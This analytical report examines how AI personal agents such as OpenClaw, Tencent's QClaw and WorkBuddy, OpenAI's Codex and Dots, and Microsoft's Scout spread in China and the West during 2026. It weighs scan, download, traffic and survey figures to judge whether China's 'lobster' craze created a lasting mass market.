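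Nobody seems to have counted the removal trade's customers. Even a count wouldn't show how many people gave up, because most people who lose interest in a program just stop opening it. Some people removed OpenClaw and later reinstalled it. A developer friend of the TMTPost columnist installed and removed it three times in three months, and concluded, "It's not that the lobster is bad, it's that I'm not ready."

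Interest in OpenClaw fell from April. Visits to its page on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, halved that month, according to Miao, and kept falling through the summer. GitHub has visitors from all over the world, so the Chinese craze alone can't explain the fall. Miao gives a cause unrelated to China. On 4 April Anthropic told customers that their Claude subscriptions would no longer cover use through OpenClaw. They would have to buy extra usage at a 30% discount or pay by the token, which Miao says multiplied the cost. Steinberger later said that tuning the program so closely to Anthropic's models had been a strategic mistake. Other users moved to rivals, especially Hermes Agent, and joked in Chinese that they had gone from raising lobsters to raising horses.

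By August even Steinberger had told a podcast by the start-up investor Y Combinator that OpenClaw was "no longer fun" and that he had started not using it, Miao reports. He also complained that every few weeks someone declared the program dead, though one supposed "OpenClaw killer" turned out to be an uninstaller.

### The end of QClaw

QClaw should have avoided many of these problems because it was cheap, a beginner could install it, and it worked through an app that almost everyone in China already had. Tencent launched a test version abroad on 21 April, promising that people without technical skills could have it running within three minutes (Tencent, 2026).

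But according to the TMTPost columnist, visits to QClaw fell by 99% that same month. The column doesn't say whether this means the website or the app. If it means the website, the drop mostly shows that new people stopped coming, since anyone who had installed the program could keep using it through WeChat without returning to the site. Even so, a mass-market product can't last long without new users. Updates to the international version slowed too. In August, the latest entry in that version's *Changelog* (2026) was dated 10 June, for an update that let users earn credits by inviting friends.

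QClaw's product head left at the end of June. In July, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯QClaw宣布12月24日停运，即日起停止新用户注册* (2026), reports emerged that Tencent was moving the product and part of its team to the department that makes WorkBuddy. On 24 September Tencent announced QClaw's closure and stopped new registrations and renewals. Existing users could keep using it until the service ends at 00:00 on 24 December. After that, only backup and data transfer will work, according to 环球网's *腾讯QClaw微信远程办公AI助手宣布将于12月24日正式停止运营* (2026).

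Tencent confirmed the shutdown date in a statement to the news site The Paper (澎湃新闻, *腾讯回应AI助手QClaw将停运*, 2026). The company said users had widely praised QClaw, and that it was closing the service because of business adjustments, to "further integrate resources" and offer better agents. It offered a tool for moving data to WorkBuddy, and 1,000 WorkBuddy credits to everyone who moved. The TMTPost columnist saw the news on WeChat, where almost nobody was sharing it, and the few people who commented said they had expected it.

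Tencent's explanation is vague but has some basis. The company had two agents that did similar work, and its competitors were merging theirs as well. Alibaba combined the technology behind three agent products in July, ByteDance moved its agent teams under Doubao in August, and Baidu folded its programming assistant into DuMate. In early 2026 nobody knew what an agent for the public should look like, so it was reasonable for a large company to try several and later keep the one people used most. On this reading, QClaw lost a competition inside Tencent. That still weakens the case for a mass market, because the winner was a tool for office work.

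### What the craze may have left behind

Thorbecke only partly fits among the sceptics. She thought Western observers had fixed on the least important part of the story, because a fad could fade and still leave China's AI industry better off. After months of price wars, agents gave model companies a reason to charge more for tokens. They also gave those companies feedback from messy, real tasks, which lets models learn in ways that standard tests don't. She expected the substantial revenue to come from businesses, even if consumers lost interest.

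The craze did generate some revenue. Tech Buzz China Insider reports that sales and use of Zhipu's and MiniMax's models rose sharply as agents took off, and it attributes the rise in their share prices to real demand. This is better evidence for Thorbecke's point about tokens than for any claim about ordinary users in China, because MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad and agents that users have forgotten still generate sales by checking in every half hour.

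The workplace products are the better evidence. Tencent's WorkBuddy had about 21 million visits in June, the most of any desktop office agent in the figures the TMTPost columnist cites. At the end of August, 第一财经's *AI进化速递丨OpenClaw 2.0正式发布* (2026) reported that Tencent had urgently added capacity for WorkBuddy after a surge in calls to a preview of its new Hy4 model. ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot have released Doubao Work, QwenWork and Kimi Work, respectively. Miao thinks office agents can do 90% of what a general agent like OpenClaw does, with clearer prices, and are easier to start using.

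Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) gives an example of what such a product can do for someone who isn't a programmer. Wang Guoyin, who works for the dairy company Mengniu and knew cattle, used WorkBuddy to build a tool that helps with a recurring problem, diagnosing sick animals. When a farm worker reports that a cow has a fever or is giving less milk, the agent asks further questions and suggests a diagnosis. Mengniu says that assessing a case at a farm now takes about two hours instead of a day and a half.

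The lobster craze may have contributed to this, since it made many managers aware of agents. But Tencent was already testing WorkBuddy internally in February, before the queue formed, according to Caixin Global. Xinhua also cites a survey by the Shaqiu think tank in which the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. OpenClaw didn't exist until almost a year after the end of 2024, so it can't account for the whole rise, and the survey doesn't show how much of the rise came after March. Xinhua gives no user numbers for Doubao Work, QwenWork or Kimi Work, so it is less certain that they are growing than that WorkBuddy is.

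The sceptics' doubts about money also apply to the successors. Miao mentions that subsidies helped the office agents beat OpenClaw, so their low prices may not last either. In a global survey by the consulting firm KPMG, which Xinhua also cites, 88% of organisations were building agents into their systems, but only 24% reported a return on investment across several uses of AI.

### What would decide between the two views

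The most useful figure would be the share of people who installed an agent in March and were still giving it tasks in September. It should count only tasks that a person started, because a timer can keep an agent running for months after its owner has stopped using it. If a fifth of them were still active, it would be hard to call the craze mere promotion. If only one or two in a hundred were, what CFR calls a mass market would look more like a large number of people trying agents out. Visits, downloads, token sales and the number of companies that say they use agents don't measure this.

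Data on full-price renewals would also help, because it would separate people who find an agent worth paying for from people using up free credits. A breakdown of WorkBuddy's users would help as well. If many of them are former QClaw owners who pay for it themselves, the craze created lasting customers who switched products. If most are employees whose company bought the software, agents in China are spreading through workplaces, and the queues had little to do with it. Tencent will soon be able to check some of this by counting how many QClaw users accept the 1,000 credits and how many still use WorkBuddy after those credits run out.

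## The view that the West took another route to ordinary users

CFR describes the United States as behind in spreading agents, but the same events could also mean that adoption in the West took a different form and wasn't simply slower. Enthusiasts ran OpenClaw themselves, while most other people who used an agent got a packaged one, directly from an AI company or through their employer. Nobody seems to have argued this at length. It is an inference from product launches, scattered reporting and usage data, and the best data comes from OpenAI, which sells agents.

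### Enthusiasts at home

*OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (Vanian, 2026), a CNBC article from the month of the Shenzhen queue, describes OpenClaw's users as developers and hobbyists running agents on their home computers. Jay Goldberg, a Wall Street analyst, had bought a Mac Mini to try it. He wanted an agent to read the ten or so emails a week that he dreads and tell him when to pick his children up early or dress them for picture day. But he found the program "incredibly insecure" and his computer "kind of half working", and he was watching TikTok videos to learn more before trusting it. He had much the same problems as the people in Shenzhen, but no Tencent engineer to help him fix them.

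Gavriel Cohen, an Israeli developer, wanted to use OpenClaw for his marketing agency, but he noticed a security problem: it failed to tell one WhatsApp group from another. He worried that a colleague who asked about a meeting would hear about his daughter's ballet class. So he spent several days writing his own version, NanoClaw, with help from Claude Code, which few people could do.

The project itself discouraged beginners. In January a maintainer known as Shadow warned on Discord that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for people who don't know how to use a command line. Tencent's installation desks let people avoid the command line but didn't reduce the danger Shadow warned about.

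### Agents from the AI companies

Codex, which OpenAI released in April 2025 as a programming agent, has the largest published user numbers. It had more than 1.6 million weekly users in early March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By 2 June it had more than 5 million, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that about 20% were knowledge workers rather than developers, which would mean roughly a million people using an agent for things like reports and spreadsheets.

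In July OpenAI added ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, and the two products together passed 10 million weekly users within two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) notes that this figure counts users, not paying customers. In August Altman claimed 20 million active users for Codex, 虎嗅网 reports. By then OpenAI had moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, where people could come across it without looking for it. These figures come from OpenAI and none is limited to the West, so they may include a few people like the young professionals near Hangzhou who were learning to get around OpenAI's block on China.

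Codex and ChatGPT Work mostly do jobs that a user hands them. The closer equivalents of OpenClaw are always-on personal agents, and these arrived later:

| Agent | Date in 2026 | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Scout | 2 June | Selected customers and organisations in an early-access programme |
| Meta's Muse | 8 September | People in the United States, with a free tier |
| OpenAI's Dots | Late September | Mostly Pro and Business Premium customers, in some countries outside the EU |
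| Anthropic's Claude Duet | 21 October | Users of a research preview |
| Dots, second stage | 2 December | ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide |

A Dot does the kind of errand that OpenClaw's users had to set up by hand. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, it finds that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Meta's Muse runs on its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) quotes a Meta executive who expects the free tier to be enough for the vast majority of users.

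Neither product gets rid of the token costs that put people off in China. An OpenClaw user's bill grows with use, whereas a company that sells a packaged agent decides whose use it can afford. When Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, asked Altman why only Pro subscribers could have Dots at first, Altman said the feature needed a lot of computing power. A Pro plan starts at $100 a month, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026), whereas Plus costs $20. OpenAI could include Plus subscribers only after it had made its models more efficient.

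Anthropic had Cowork before Duet, and extended it to the web and mobile phones in July, according to a weekly round-up by the company Anuma. Google's position is less clear. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, lists it with Amazon, Apple and Microsoft as companies that had talking points before they had products. He thinks SpaceXAI, formed when xAI merged into SpaceX, may have moved first among the big companies, with an assistant called Grok Bot.

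These dates support part of CFR's case. An American who wanted a cheap, always-on agent from a large company had to wait until September, while Tencent was testing QClaw six months earlier. But the American companies don't look slow on agents that do office work.

### What Steinberger did at OpenAI

Altman said in February that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents". CFR reports that Altman, who had been impressed when OpenClaw sorted his morning email, later announced that OpenAI was building a replacement for it. Dots fit that description, but Samir Ahmed led the work on them, according to Ortiz, and it isn't clear what Steinberger contributed.

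In an article on 虎嗅网, Miao sees more of Steinberger's influence in Codex. It adopted his method of running several agents in parallel on tasks that last for hours, and in April it gained a memory that carries over between sessions, much like OpenClaw's. Codex also offers skills that OpenAI selects and checks for safety, which Miao reads as a lesson from OpenClaw's trouble with malicious skills. Much of Steinberger's own coding over the summer, though, went into Crabbox, a tool that lets programmers run tests on rented computers. It had only about 1,300 stars on GitHub, and ordinary users are unlikely to need it.

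### Agents from employers

The best evidence that people encountered agents at work comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and outside academics. It covered everyone who used ChatGPT or Codex over 28 days in May and June. Under 1% of those with personal accounts had used Codex at least once, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts and nearly all of OpenAI's own employees.

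All three groups had access to the same models, so the authors argue that the gap reflects people's circumstances: whether the agent can reach the relevant files, what managers expect, and whether colleagues know how to use it. An employer can provide all of these, but someone using a chatbot alone at home has to manage without them. Xiong described a similar problem in China, where people had an agent but couldn't think what to do with it.

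The gap probably overstates the employer's role, because Codex began as a programming tool and a company that pays for ChatGPT is more likely to employ programmers. The percentages also don't show that most Codex users came through work. Even at a rate of 1%, people with personal accounts could still be the majority of Codex users if they outnumber those with business accounts by more than about 17 to one.

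Microsoft shows how an open framework can reach office workers who have not installed it. Omar Shahine, a Microsoft executive, used OpenClaw at home to draft emails and check concert-ticket prices. He demonstrated it to colleagues in February, and by the end of March his job was to bring it to Microsoft 365, the company's office software. Meanwhile, another employee had built ClawPilot, a desktop agent inspired by OpenClaw that anyone at Microsoft could use. GeekWire (2026) reports that ClawPilot grew from 100 daily users to more than 3,000 in the week to 1 May.

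Microsoft was testing OpenClaw but thought it too dangerous to sell. In March its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an investors' conference that if he released OpenClaw, people would consider it "Microsoft launching a virus", according to Reworked (2026). Microsoft's security team advised against running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer.

Microsoft (2026) announced its answer, Scout, in June. Each agent has its own identity in the employer's directory, so administrators can trace what it does. It can reach only approved files and services, and a sensitive action can require a person's sign-off. To get Scout, an organisation had to join the early-access programme and set policies for its devices, and each user needed a licence for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. The IT department therefore decides who gets an agent, whereas in China people queued outside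 Tencent for one.

Promotion also played a part in the West. 404 Media obtained an internal strategy document for Scout, which set out a plan to "make people addicted" before adding more functions. The sceptics' complaint about manufactured demand in China could therefore also apply to Scout's maker in Washington state. Adoption through employers was still limited in June, when Semafor reported that software engineers had gained most from agents and that workers in other roles had been slower to take them up.

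### Anthropic's subscription decision

Users of an open framework still depend on whoever supplies the model. Most early OpenClaw users ran it on Claude, and many paid through a flat subscription of $20 to $200 a month. In February Anthropic changed its terms to forbid this use of subscriptions. On 3 April Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, announced that the company would start enforcing the rule the next day.

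Customers could still use Claude with OpenClaw, but they had to pay for it separately, either by the token or through a system called "extra usage". TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) quotes the company's email, which offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. Another copy of the email, in the online discussion *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, gave customers until 17 April to claim the credit and offered discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance. Subscriptions still covered Anthropic's own agents, Claude Code and Cowork.

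The change could be expensive. At $5 per million tokens, the agent in the monthly bill example above costs about $175 a month before discounts, compared with $20 for the cheapest paid plan. VentureBeat (2026) reports that some subscribers had been using tokens worth hundreds or even thousands of dollars more than they paid.

Anthropic said the reason was capacity. "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", Cherny said in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). This had a technical basis, because Claude Code is designed to save computing power by reusing text that the model has recently processed, and OpenClaw often failed to do so. CFR stresses that the decision also made a rival's tool harder to use while Anthropic was improving its own. Both can be true, and a company short of computing power had good reason to save it for its own products.

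Steinberger said he had pushed Anthropic to reconsider, and he shared ways around the restriction. By then he worked for OpenAI, which had its own interest in the dispute. When Anthropic changed its terms again in May, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

The restriction did not last. According to OpenClaw documentation from late April, reported by the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC, Anthropic's staff had allowed the practice again. In mid-May Anthropic announced a formal scheme under which subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for outside agents, with usage charged at the per-token price. At $5 per million tokens, a $20 credit would pay for about three of the illustrative agent's 30 monthly jobs. Users complained loudly. Anthropic paused the scheme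 on 15 June, the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that outside apps "still draw from your subscription limits".

OpenClaw users can again run the program on a Claude subscription, but only as long as Anthropic permits it. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page forbids outside developers from routing requests through customers' plans on their behalf, and says Anthropic may enforce this without notice. OpenClaw now works through the customer's own copy of Claude Code, which handles the login. OpenClaw's *Anthropic* page warns that billing can change even if OpenClaw's code doesn't.

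Users can limit this power by switching models, and OpenClaw also accepts subscriptions from OpenAI and several Chinese companies. Prices have also fallen. The same page lists Anthropic's small model, Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million tokens for shorter inputs, a third of what MiniMax charged in March. At that price, the illustrative agent's input would cost about $3.50 a month.

### Employers' bans and the missing super-app

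The evidence for bans by Western employers is thin. People usually cite Steinberger's remark about getting fired, but it doesn't identify a specific ban or show how many there were. There is better evidence of caution. Microsoft's security team put its advice in writing, and Cohen told Vanian that he might accept the risks at home but wouldn't connect his customers' data to the program. Semafor wrote that companies had largely been waiting for someone to fix the security problems. But state-owned companies and banks in China also faced restrictions on OpenClaw, so caution at work can't explain the whole difference.

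The West also lacks an app that combines messaging, payment and other services as WeChat does, so an agent must deal with each service separately. The American companies have started to work around this. Muse is available inside WhatsApp, as The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition* describes, and it browses websites and fills in forms as a person would. A Dot can log in to websites with passwords the user has stored in ChatGPT, and in the United States it can make purchases through ChatGPT Wallet if the user approves each one. Using websites this way requires no agreement between rival companies, but it is less reliable than a built-in connection because a website can change its layout or block automated visitors.

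### Europe waited longer

Europeans got packaged personal agents later than Americans, if at all. Dots reached the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland on 2 December, more than two months after their launch. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, reports that neither Muse nor Claude Duet was yet available to European consumers.

OpenClaw had no such delay, since anyone in Europe could download it from the day Steinberger published it. During the autumn, a technically skilled person in Vienna therefore had more reason to run it than a similar person in Chicago, who could simply open Muse, though this doesn't show that more Europeans ran it.

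Regulation is a likely cause of the delay, but EU law can't be the only one, because the UK, which is outside the EU, also waited for Dots. Steinberger complained about regulation when he announced that he was moving from Europe to the United States. OpenAI was also short of computing power for the product, which may have made it slower to add countries.

### Are packaged agents a different product?

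Codex isn't an open framework, so its 20 million users don't belong in a count of OpenClaw adoption. Adding them to the number of OpenClaw instances would not show that the West was ahead all along.

But the objection also applies to China. QClaw and most of the other lobsters were packaged agents, and CFR counts them as part of China's success. Excluding packaged agents would remove QClaw's million users and everyone who moved on to WorkBuddy from China's count, leaving mainly the people who installed OpenClaw itself or rented a server for it. A comparison that includes packaged agents should also include Codex and Muse.

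The products are also connected. Scout runs on OpenClaw, and Microsoft is contributing code to the open project so that organisations can check whether their installations meet their security rules. An office worker who uses Scout uses the framework indirectly, much as a QClaw user did.

The distinction matters more for safety. Someone who runs OpenClaw can leave the Gateway open to the internet or install a malicious skill from a stranger. A Dots user has no Gateway to misconfigure, but still depends on OpenAI to stop instructions hidden in an email from misleading the agent.

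## How large the difference was

If CFR is right that China's platforms and officials created a mass market, China should have more agents per person than the United States, and its lead should have lasted beyond the spring. If the sceptics are right, use should have peaked around March and then fallen, more steeply in China than in countries that had no installation queues. If people in the West mostly used packaged agents, OpenClaw should be fairly rare there, and counting only OpenClaw users would miss most Western users of agents.

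Nobody has published a direct count of people who use agents in either place. The available figures come from internet scans, download counters, web traffic, token sales, company announcements and surveys. Only the scans give OpenClaw figures by country.

### Counting instances from outside

Security companies look for OpenClaw by contacting billions of internet addresses and checking for signs of it, such as the title of its control page or an answer on port 18789, the numbered channel its Gateway uses by default. A scan therefore finds only instances exposed to the internet, and it lists each one under the country where the server is, even if the owner lives elsewhere.

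Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reported 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. The United States had the most, followed by China and Singapore. At least 30% of the instances ran on Alibaba's cloud, though Censys thought it was probably better at detecting instances there than on other clouds.

In February another security company, SecurityScorecard, found that China had the most exposed OpenClaw instances. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that it found 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* says the company found more than 40,000 in its first 24 hours of scanning, and the number kept growing. By mid-March it had found 85,000 in China and 48,900 in the United States. CFR uses these figures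 to show that China was ahead.

Chinese authorities published a much lower number the same week. Zhao (2026), in *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*, reports that a centre under the Ministry of Public Security had found more than 200,000 active "internet assets" worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China. SecurityScorecard's figure for China is nearly four times as high. The centre didn't explain in its warning how it counted, so it is hard to know which figure is more accurate.

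On 31 March a security blogger searched Censys again and found 63,070 live instances, about half of them on the clouds of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) compares this with a February figure of 135,000 from SecurityScorecard and concludes that exposure had roughly halved in six weeks. That conclusion seems too confident, because SecurityScorecard's mid-March figures for China and the United States alone add up to nearly 134,000. Either half the world's exposed instances disappeared in two weeks, or Censys and SecurityScorecard were counting differently.

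The most useful scans come from Bitsight, an American security company, because the same scanner produced figures for two dates. On 10 June its table showed 36,350 instances in China and 22,449 in the United States. On 30 July the figures were 21,241 in China and 20,417 in the United States.

Capelouto wrote on 1 September that the United States now had more instances than China, but gave no figures or source. The claim is plausible because China was only 824 instances ahead in Bitsight's July table. If each country's count had kept falling at its earlier rate, the United States would have passed China within about four days.

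| Date in 2026 | Source | World | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Second | First |
| February | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 | First | Second |
| 13 March | Ministry of Public Security centre, in Zhao | Over 200,000 | About 23,000 | Not given |
| Mid-March | SecurityScorecard, in CFR | Not given | 85,000 | 48,900 |
| 31 March | Censys search by CyberDesserts | 63,070 | About half on Chinese companies' clouds | Not given |
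| 10 June | Bitsight | About 95,800 | 36,350 | 22,449 |
| 30 July | Bitsight | About 70,200 | 21,241 | 20,417 |
| 1 September | Capelouto | Not given | Behind the US | Ahead of China |

These rows can't be read as a growth curve because the methods behind them differ too much. But the sources that cover both countries consistently show China ahead from February until about the end of July.

### Instances per person

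In SecurityScorecard's figures for mid-March, at the height of the craze, China had 1.7 times as many exposed instances as the United States. But it has 4.1 times as many people (about 1.41 billion, compared with about 342 million), so it had only 60 exposed instances per million people, while the United States had 143.

The June figures give a similar result:

- China: 36,350 ÷ 1,410 million people ≈ 26 per million
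- United States: 22,449 ÷ 342 million people ≈ 66 per million

By 30 July the figures were 15 and 60. On this measure, China led in total but never per person. CFR could reply that total scale is what matters in a race to deploy AI, and that a large country can have a bigger market without a higher rate. But if China's platforms were unusually good at getting OpenClaw to ordinary people, one would expect the rate to be higher there too.

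Exposed copies of OpenClaw were more than twice as common per person in the United States as in China. This also counts slightly against the view that the West took up agent frameworks differently, with OpenClaw remaining a hobby for enthusiasts in the United States.

Bitsight's tables show how other places compare:

| Place | 10 June | 30 July | Change | Per million people in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
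| China | 36,350 | 21,241 | −42% | 26 |
| United States | 22,449 | 20,417 | −9% | 66 |
| Singapore | 7,869 | 5,604 | −29% | About 1,300 |
| Germany | 6,040 | 4,511 | −25% | 72 |
| Hong Kong | 3,553 | 2,648 | −25% | About 470 |
| Japan | 2,861 | 1,788 | −38% | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 2,229 | 1,695 | −24% | 32 |

Germany was slightly ahead of the United States, while the UK was closer to China. The sceptics were right that the count fell faster in China than elsewhere, and China accounted for nearly 60% of the worldwide drop. But Japan's count fell almost as fast, and those of Germany and the UK each fell by about a quarter, though neither country had had a craze on China's scale. The American count was unusual because it hardly fell.

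### What the scans miss

Singapore has 1,300 OpenClaw instances per million people, twenty times the American rate. But Singapore is a hub for data centres, and people elsewhere, presumably including some in China, rent servers there. The gap therefore overstates how much more interested Singaporeans are in OpenClaw than Americans.

Mainland Chinese users running instances in Singapore and Hong Kong probably wouldn't alone change the ranking per person. If every instance in those two places belonged to someone in mainland China, the Chinese rate in June would rise from 26 to 34 per million, still about half the American rate. Chinese users could also rent servers in the United States, but nearly half of the American instances would have to be theirs for the two rates to match.

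Instances that scans cannot detect are a bigger problem. Bitsight assigned 94% of its June observations to technology companies and 4% to telecommunications companies, largely because such companies own the addresses their customers use. The scans therefore seem to detect mostly rented servers. They miss a Mac Mini behind a home router in Chicago, a laptop running QClaw in Shenzhen, and the instance of anyone who follows OpenClaw's advice and connects through an encrypted tunnel.

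The number of hidden instances may be very large. China Innovation Watch reported on 9 March that Tencent Cloud had passed 100,000 OpenClaw users on its cheap rented servers. At the end of March, CyberDesserts found about 14,000 exposed instances on Tencent's cloud, or one for every seven users. The other users may have stopped using the program, shared a server or blocked outside access from the start.

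China could have led per person in June only if each visible instance there represented at least two and a half times as many real instances as each visible one in the United States. Tencent's figures show that this could be true, but nobody has a comparable figure for American clouds or homes. According to the Chinese authorities' warning, as carried by 环球网, 85% of OpenClaw instances were exposed to the public internet, which would mean that few were hidden. But the centre that counted them tracks "internet assets" and is very unlikely to have looked inside home networks, so the percentage probably covers only the instances it could find.

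A falling count is ambiguous for the same reason. CyberDesserts points out that an owner who closes the port disappears from the scan while the agent keeps running, so some of China's 42% drop may come from people who made their agents safer. Counts from September onwards are even harder to interpret. Miao reports on 虎嗅网 that OpenClaw 2.0 blocks setups that would put an instance on the public internet without a login, so the number of exposed instances could fall even if nobody stops using OpenClaw.

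### Downloads and web traffic

People who install OpenClaw themselves often get it from npm, a public registry of software packages that publishes weekly download counts. Miao wrote that downloads peaked at over 1.5 million a week in mid-March and had since fallen to their level before the craze. Other snapshots contradict the first half of this:

- In April Snyk, a security company, showed about 1.6 million a week, calculated as a moving average.
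- On 21 May *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent* (2026) reported 5.3 million.
- In mid-June DepScope, a site that checks software packages, showed 3.1 million.

Downloads were therefore far higher in May than at the supposed peak in March. By mid-June they had fallen more than 40%, and they may well have fallen much further by the end of August, when Miao was writing.

The rise and fall in downloads are weak evidence of how many people used OpenClaw, because the registry counts every update and every installation, including the automatic ones that programmers' test systems run all day. OpenClaw had 62 releases in the 30 days before 21 May, or about 14 a week. If some 370,000 copies had each downloaded every release, they would have produced 5.3 million downloads a week with no new users. The project then published no stable version for nearly seven weeks before 2.0, so downloads would probably have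 dropped over the summer even if every user had stayed.

Download counts can also miss users when people change how they install software. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, says weekly npm downloads of Anthropic's agent fell from about 13 million to 8 million because people switched to other ways of installing it. One-click deployment could cause a similar undercount of Chinese users, since a cloud company can download OpenClaw once and copy it to thousands of servers.

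The totals are also worldwide, so they can't show a purely Chinese decline. The closest figures to Chinese ones are downloads of the connectors that link OpenClaw to Chinese apps. On 21 May, Tencent's WeChat connector had about 231,000 weekly downloads, and the one for Feishu, which also serves its international version Lark, had about 116,000. Two and a half months after the Shenzhen queue, then, a fair number of machines were still installing or updating software that is useful mainly to people in China. Without the same figures for March and September, it is impossible to tell whether downloads were falling as the craze ended or holding steady.

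Visits to OpenClaw's GitHub page peaked at about 28.8 million, dropped to 14.2 million in April and were below 10 million just before version 2.0. New stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again, fell 98%, from about 41,000 a week in February and March to about 800 a week in late August. But most people on GitHub are programmers, and someone who used a ready-made agent from Tencent or Baidu had no reason to visit the page.

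Hermes Agent was gaining almost 9,000 stars a week in late August, more than ten times as many as OpenClaw. According to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, interest in it accelerated in late April and May, just after OpenClaw's traffic halved. Open agent frameworks as a group therefore declined less than OpenClaw, though nobody has broken down the shift to Hermes Agent by country.

### Tokens sold through OpenRouter

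Token sales are closer to actual use, because an idle agent uses no tokens. On 24 February the ten most used models on OpenRouter processed about 8.7 trillion tokens, of which Chinese models processed 5.3 trillion, or 61%. China Innovation Watch attributes this to demand from OpenClaw. Its summary mistakenly describes the 61% as a share of all tokens on OpenRouter, rather than of those processed by the top ten models.

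This share measures where the models come from, not where the users live. OpenRouter's data also excludes tokens that people buy directly from a model company or through a subscription, so it leaves out the Claude subscribers who were OpenClaw's core users in early 2026 and the customers of Alibaba's model plan for OpenClaw.

OpenRouter also ranks the applications that agree to identify themselves. OpenClaw used 173 billion tokens on 21 May, down from 186 billion on 10 May, while Hermes Agent rose from 224 billion to 458 billion. OpenClaw's 173 billion could come from roughly 150,000 agents like the one in the monthly bill example above, which uses about 1.17 million tokens a day, or from fewer than 3,500 power users at 50 million each. The total therefore doesn't show whether OpenClaw has a modest public following or a small group of very busy programmers.

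In August, Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation* listed OpenClaw ninth among coding applications on OpenRouter, with about 165 billion tokens "in the current window". The listing doesn't define the window, so the figure can't show whether use held steady since May.

### The claim of 20 million users

The largest figure for OpenClaw is 20 million monthly active users after "just one month". It comes from a 1 April article by SUFE, a Shanghai university, which gives no source. The figure also appears to be worldwide, so even if it is right, it is not a count of Chinese users.

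The figure is almost certainly wrong. The project has no obvious way to count its users, because OpenClaw runs on their own machines and doesn't require them to register an account. The largest scan, by the Chinese authorities, found 200,000 instances, so the figure would imply a hundred users for each one. Even if downloads had stayed at Miao's peak of 1.5 million a week for a whole month, and each had been by a different person, the total would have been about six million. The figure may originally have been a count of website visits, since GitHub traffic was about that high in the spring, but nothing confirms this.

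Better-founded numbers, such as Tencent Cloud's 100,000 users and the million people who tried QClaw, are much smaller.

The lobster stories often appear alongside an even larger number, the count of generative AI users in China. Fortune (2026), citing the government-controlled China Internet Network Information Center, puts it at more than 600 million in December 2025, up 142% in a year. That is over 40% of the population, so the potential audience for agents was very large. But the figure mostly predates OpenClaw, and it includes anyone who had asked a chatbot a question.

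### Firms that say they use agents

Businesses may matter more than individuals in the long run, but none of the measures so far captures them well, because a company's private system may not show up in a scan, on npm or on OpenRouter. Xinhua describes a factory complex in Nanjing, run by the telecoms company ZTE, where more than 80 agents decide which box goes to which point on the production line. Its supply chain operations use over 9 billion tokens a day, about a twentieth of what OpenClaw's users worldwide bought through OpenRouter on 21 May.

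The main evidence for growth is the Shaqiu survey, in which the share of Chinese firms using agents more than doubled to 40.3%. Xinhua doesn't say how many firms Shaqiu surveyed, how it chose them or what counted as an agent. Since the Chinese word for "agent" also covers chatbot personas, a firm with a talking customer-service character on its website could truthfully say it used agents.

No survey seems to have asked firms in China and in the West the same question. KPMG's 88% counts organisations worldwide that were "incorporating" agents, which could mean running a single pilot project. The gap between the two surveys more likely comes from their wording and from which organisations answered than from China being far behind the global average, which is hard to believe. OpenAI's figures for Codex use among business accounts don't allow a comparison of firms either, because they count people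 and cover only one company's customers.

Counting agents would make the comparison worse. Zhang Qianchao, a 29-year-old in Hangzhou who sells custom baseball caps abroad, runs his business with around 80 agents, as many as ZTE's factory complex uses. A fair survey would measure how many employees gave an agent a task in the past week at a random sample of firms in each country.

### How many stayed

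The most useful missing number is still retention, ideally measured 30 and 90 days after people start. Single-day counts can't provide it, because newcomers replace people who leave. If the American total is steady at 20,000, that could mean about 220 new instances a day that each last 90 days, or 670 a day that each last 30. The first would suggest a settled group of users, and the second would suggest that people try the program and drop it.

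Bitsight's two tables imply that at most 58% of the instances visible in China on 10 June were still visible 50 days later, compared with at most 91% in the United States. The true shares are lower if any new instances appeared in between. These limits apply to visible servers, not to people, and the American limit is too high to rule out much. The tables also start three months after the queue in Shenzhen, and many of the people who signed up in March may already have left by then.

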